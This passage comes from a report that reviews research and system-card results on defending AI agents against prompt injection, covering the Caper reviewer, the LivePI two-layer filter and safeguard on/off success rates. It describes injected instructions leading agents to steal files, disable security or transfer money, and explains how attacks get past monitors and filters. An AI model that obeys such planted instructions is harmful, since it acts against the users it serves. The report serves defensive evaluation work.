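Predicting the effects of commands was enough to reduce harm, but the reviewer could approve the safe commands only when it had a record of their observed effects. Adding that record raised the cost per task slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019, and the typical decision took about three seconds with or without it.

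Caper also did better than auto mode's reviewer on a broader set of 682 tasks, about 40% of which contained planted instructions. When Caper replaced the reviewer inside Claude Code, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer in place of Anthropic's models, and probably had no access to Anthropic's probe, so these figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic sells it. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper. A malicious program might detect the isolated copy and do nothing harmful there, or wait until later to do harm. Because nothing can undo a message that has already left the machine, Caper runs commands with the network switched off.

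### LivePI and its two layers

In auto mode, a model makes the final decision about an action. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a combination in which ordinary code makes that decision. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a real virtual server with working test accounts for email and group chats, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The 169 attacks tried to steal files or messages, switch off security settings, run a stranger's code or transfer money.

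Without the defence, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with all five models. OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in a group to the model under the same label as the user's own, so the model could hardly tell them apart. This is a fault in the software around the model, and a developer could fix it without either filter.

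The defence has two layers. The first searches incoming text for known patterns of injection. The second applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. The decision depends on the tool, its arguments, whether the session has taken in untrusted content, and what the first layer found, so a missed detection in the first layer can weaken the second.

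With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, the defence cut successful attacks from 46 of 169 to none. On 123 ordinary tasks with 899 tool calls, it sent eight calls to a person and blocked one. Those nine calls were 1.00% of the total and affected at most about 7% of tasks.

Several features of the test make these results look better than a deployment's would. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules for the resources that their own attacks target, such as wallet credentials, and they say the defence is not general. Many of the ordinary tasks used tools the rules don't cover, which kept interruptions low. The researchers reran the attacks with only one model and didn't adapt them to get around the defence.

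In reporting zero successful attacks, LivePI also counts an attack as stopped when the software sends the call to a person. If that person approved dangerous requests as readily as the testers in Anthropic's study, many of these attacks would go through. People might pay more attention if they got one request per hundred calls, but LivePI didn't test this.

### System cards with safeguards on and off

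Some developers report prompt injection test results in the system card, the safety report they publish with a new model. The useful figures are those for the same agent with and without its safeguards.

In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards nearly halved the success rate of a single attempt on the graphical-interface test mentioned earlier, from 17.8% to 9.7%. They reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. This second drop probably represents a difference of three scenarios, because later versions of the test have 14 scenarios and the two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14.

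Filters described as "safeguards" can also differ greatly in quality. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, the original safeguards reduced the success rate of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has the most informative tests of the probes. The company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. All the models in the table reasoned before acting.

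| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios broken, of 40, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, earlier attacker | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 |
| Sonnet 5, stronger attacker | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 |

The probes stopped four fifths of the stronger attacker's attempts that would have succeeded on Opus 5. The attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario, because an attacker that succeeds 18% of the time doesn't need many attempts. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it then attacked.

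The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less, stopping about a fifth of the attempts that would have succeeded. The injections that fooled that model were apparently often ones the probes also missed. The same filter can therefore help one model a great deal and another only a little, so a developer who changes the agent's model needs to measure the combination again.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that checks for misuse in cyberattacks and sends suspicious requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is more vulnerable to prompt injection. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. All the successful injections were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

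The coding tests use only the probes. Anthropic's figures for the probes and the reviewing model together come from browser tasks in Claude Cowork, another of its agent products.

| Model | Card | Successful attempts, without safeguards → with auto mode | Scenarios broken, without safeguards → with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |
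| Opus 5 | July | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

The rows for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are the best evidence that the combination works, because some attacks succeeded against these models without the filters. Roughly 400 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. But the attacker had only ten attempts per scenario, and in the September version, the attacks came from earlier tests against Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to auto mode. The cards don't report how the stronger coding attacker performs against both layers.

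Anthropic argues in both cards that an attack has to defeat the two layers "independently" to succeed. An attack does have to get past both, but Rehberger's result suggests that one well-chosen attack can get past each of them for the same reason. The September card is no longer the latest. Anthropic published one for Fable and Mythos 5.2 in November, with its own section on injection, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

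Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google are scarce. VentureBeat found in early 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection benchmark scores, while Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only improvements over earlier models. Neither card compared the same agent with safeguards on and off. Both companies have released newer models since, so their reporting may have changed. For OpenAI, the closest substitute is the Trajectory Labs result for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Auto-review.

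The September card includes Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in a test by Gray Swan that used attacks from public contests. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 9.2% chance of success against Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their protections against injection, and ran the other models through their public services, which may include such protections. The results therefore can't be used to compare the two companies' filters or to measure how much protection Google's add.
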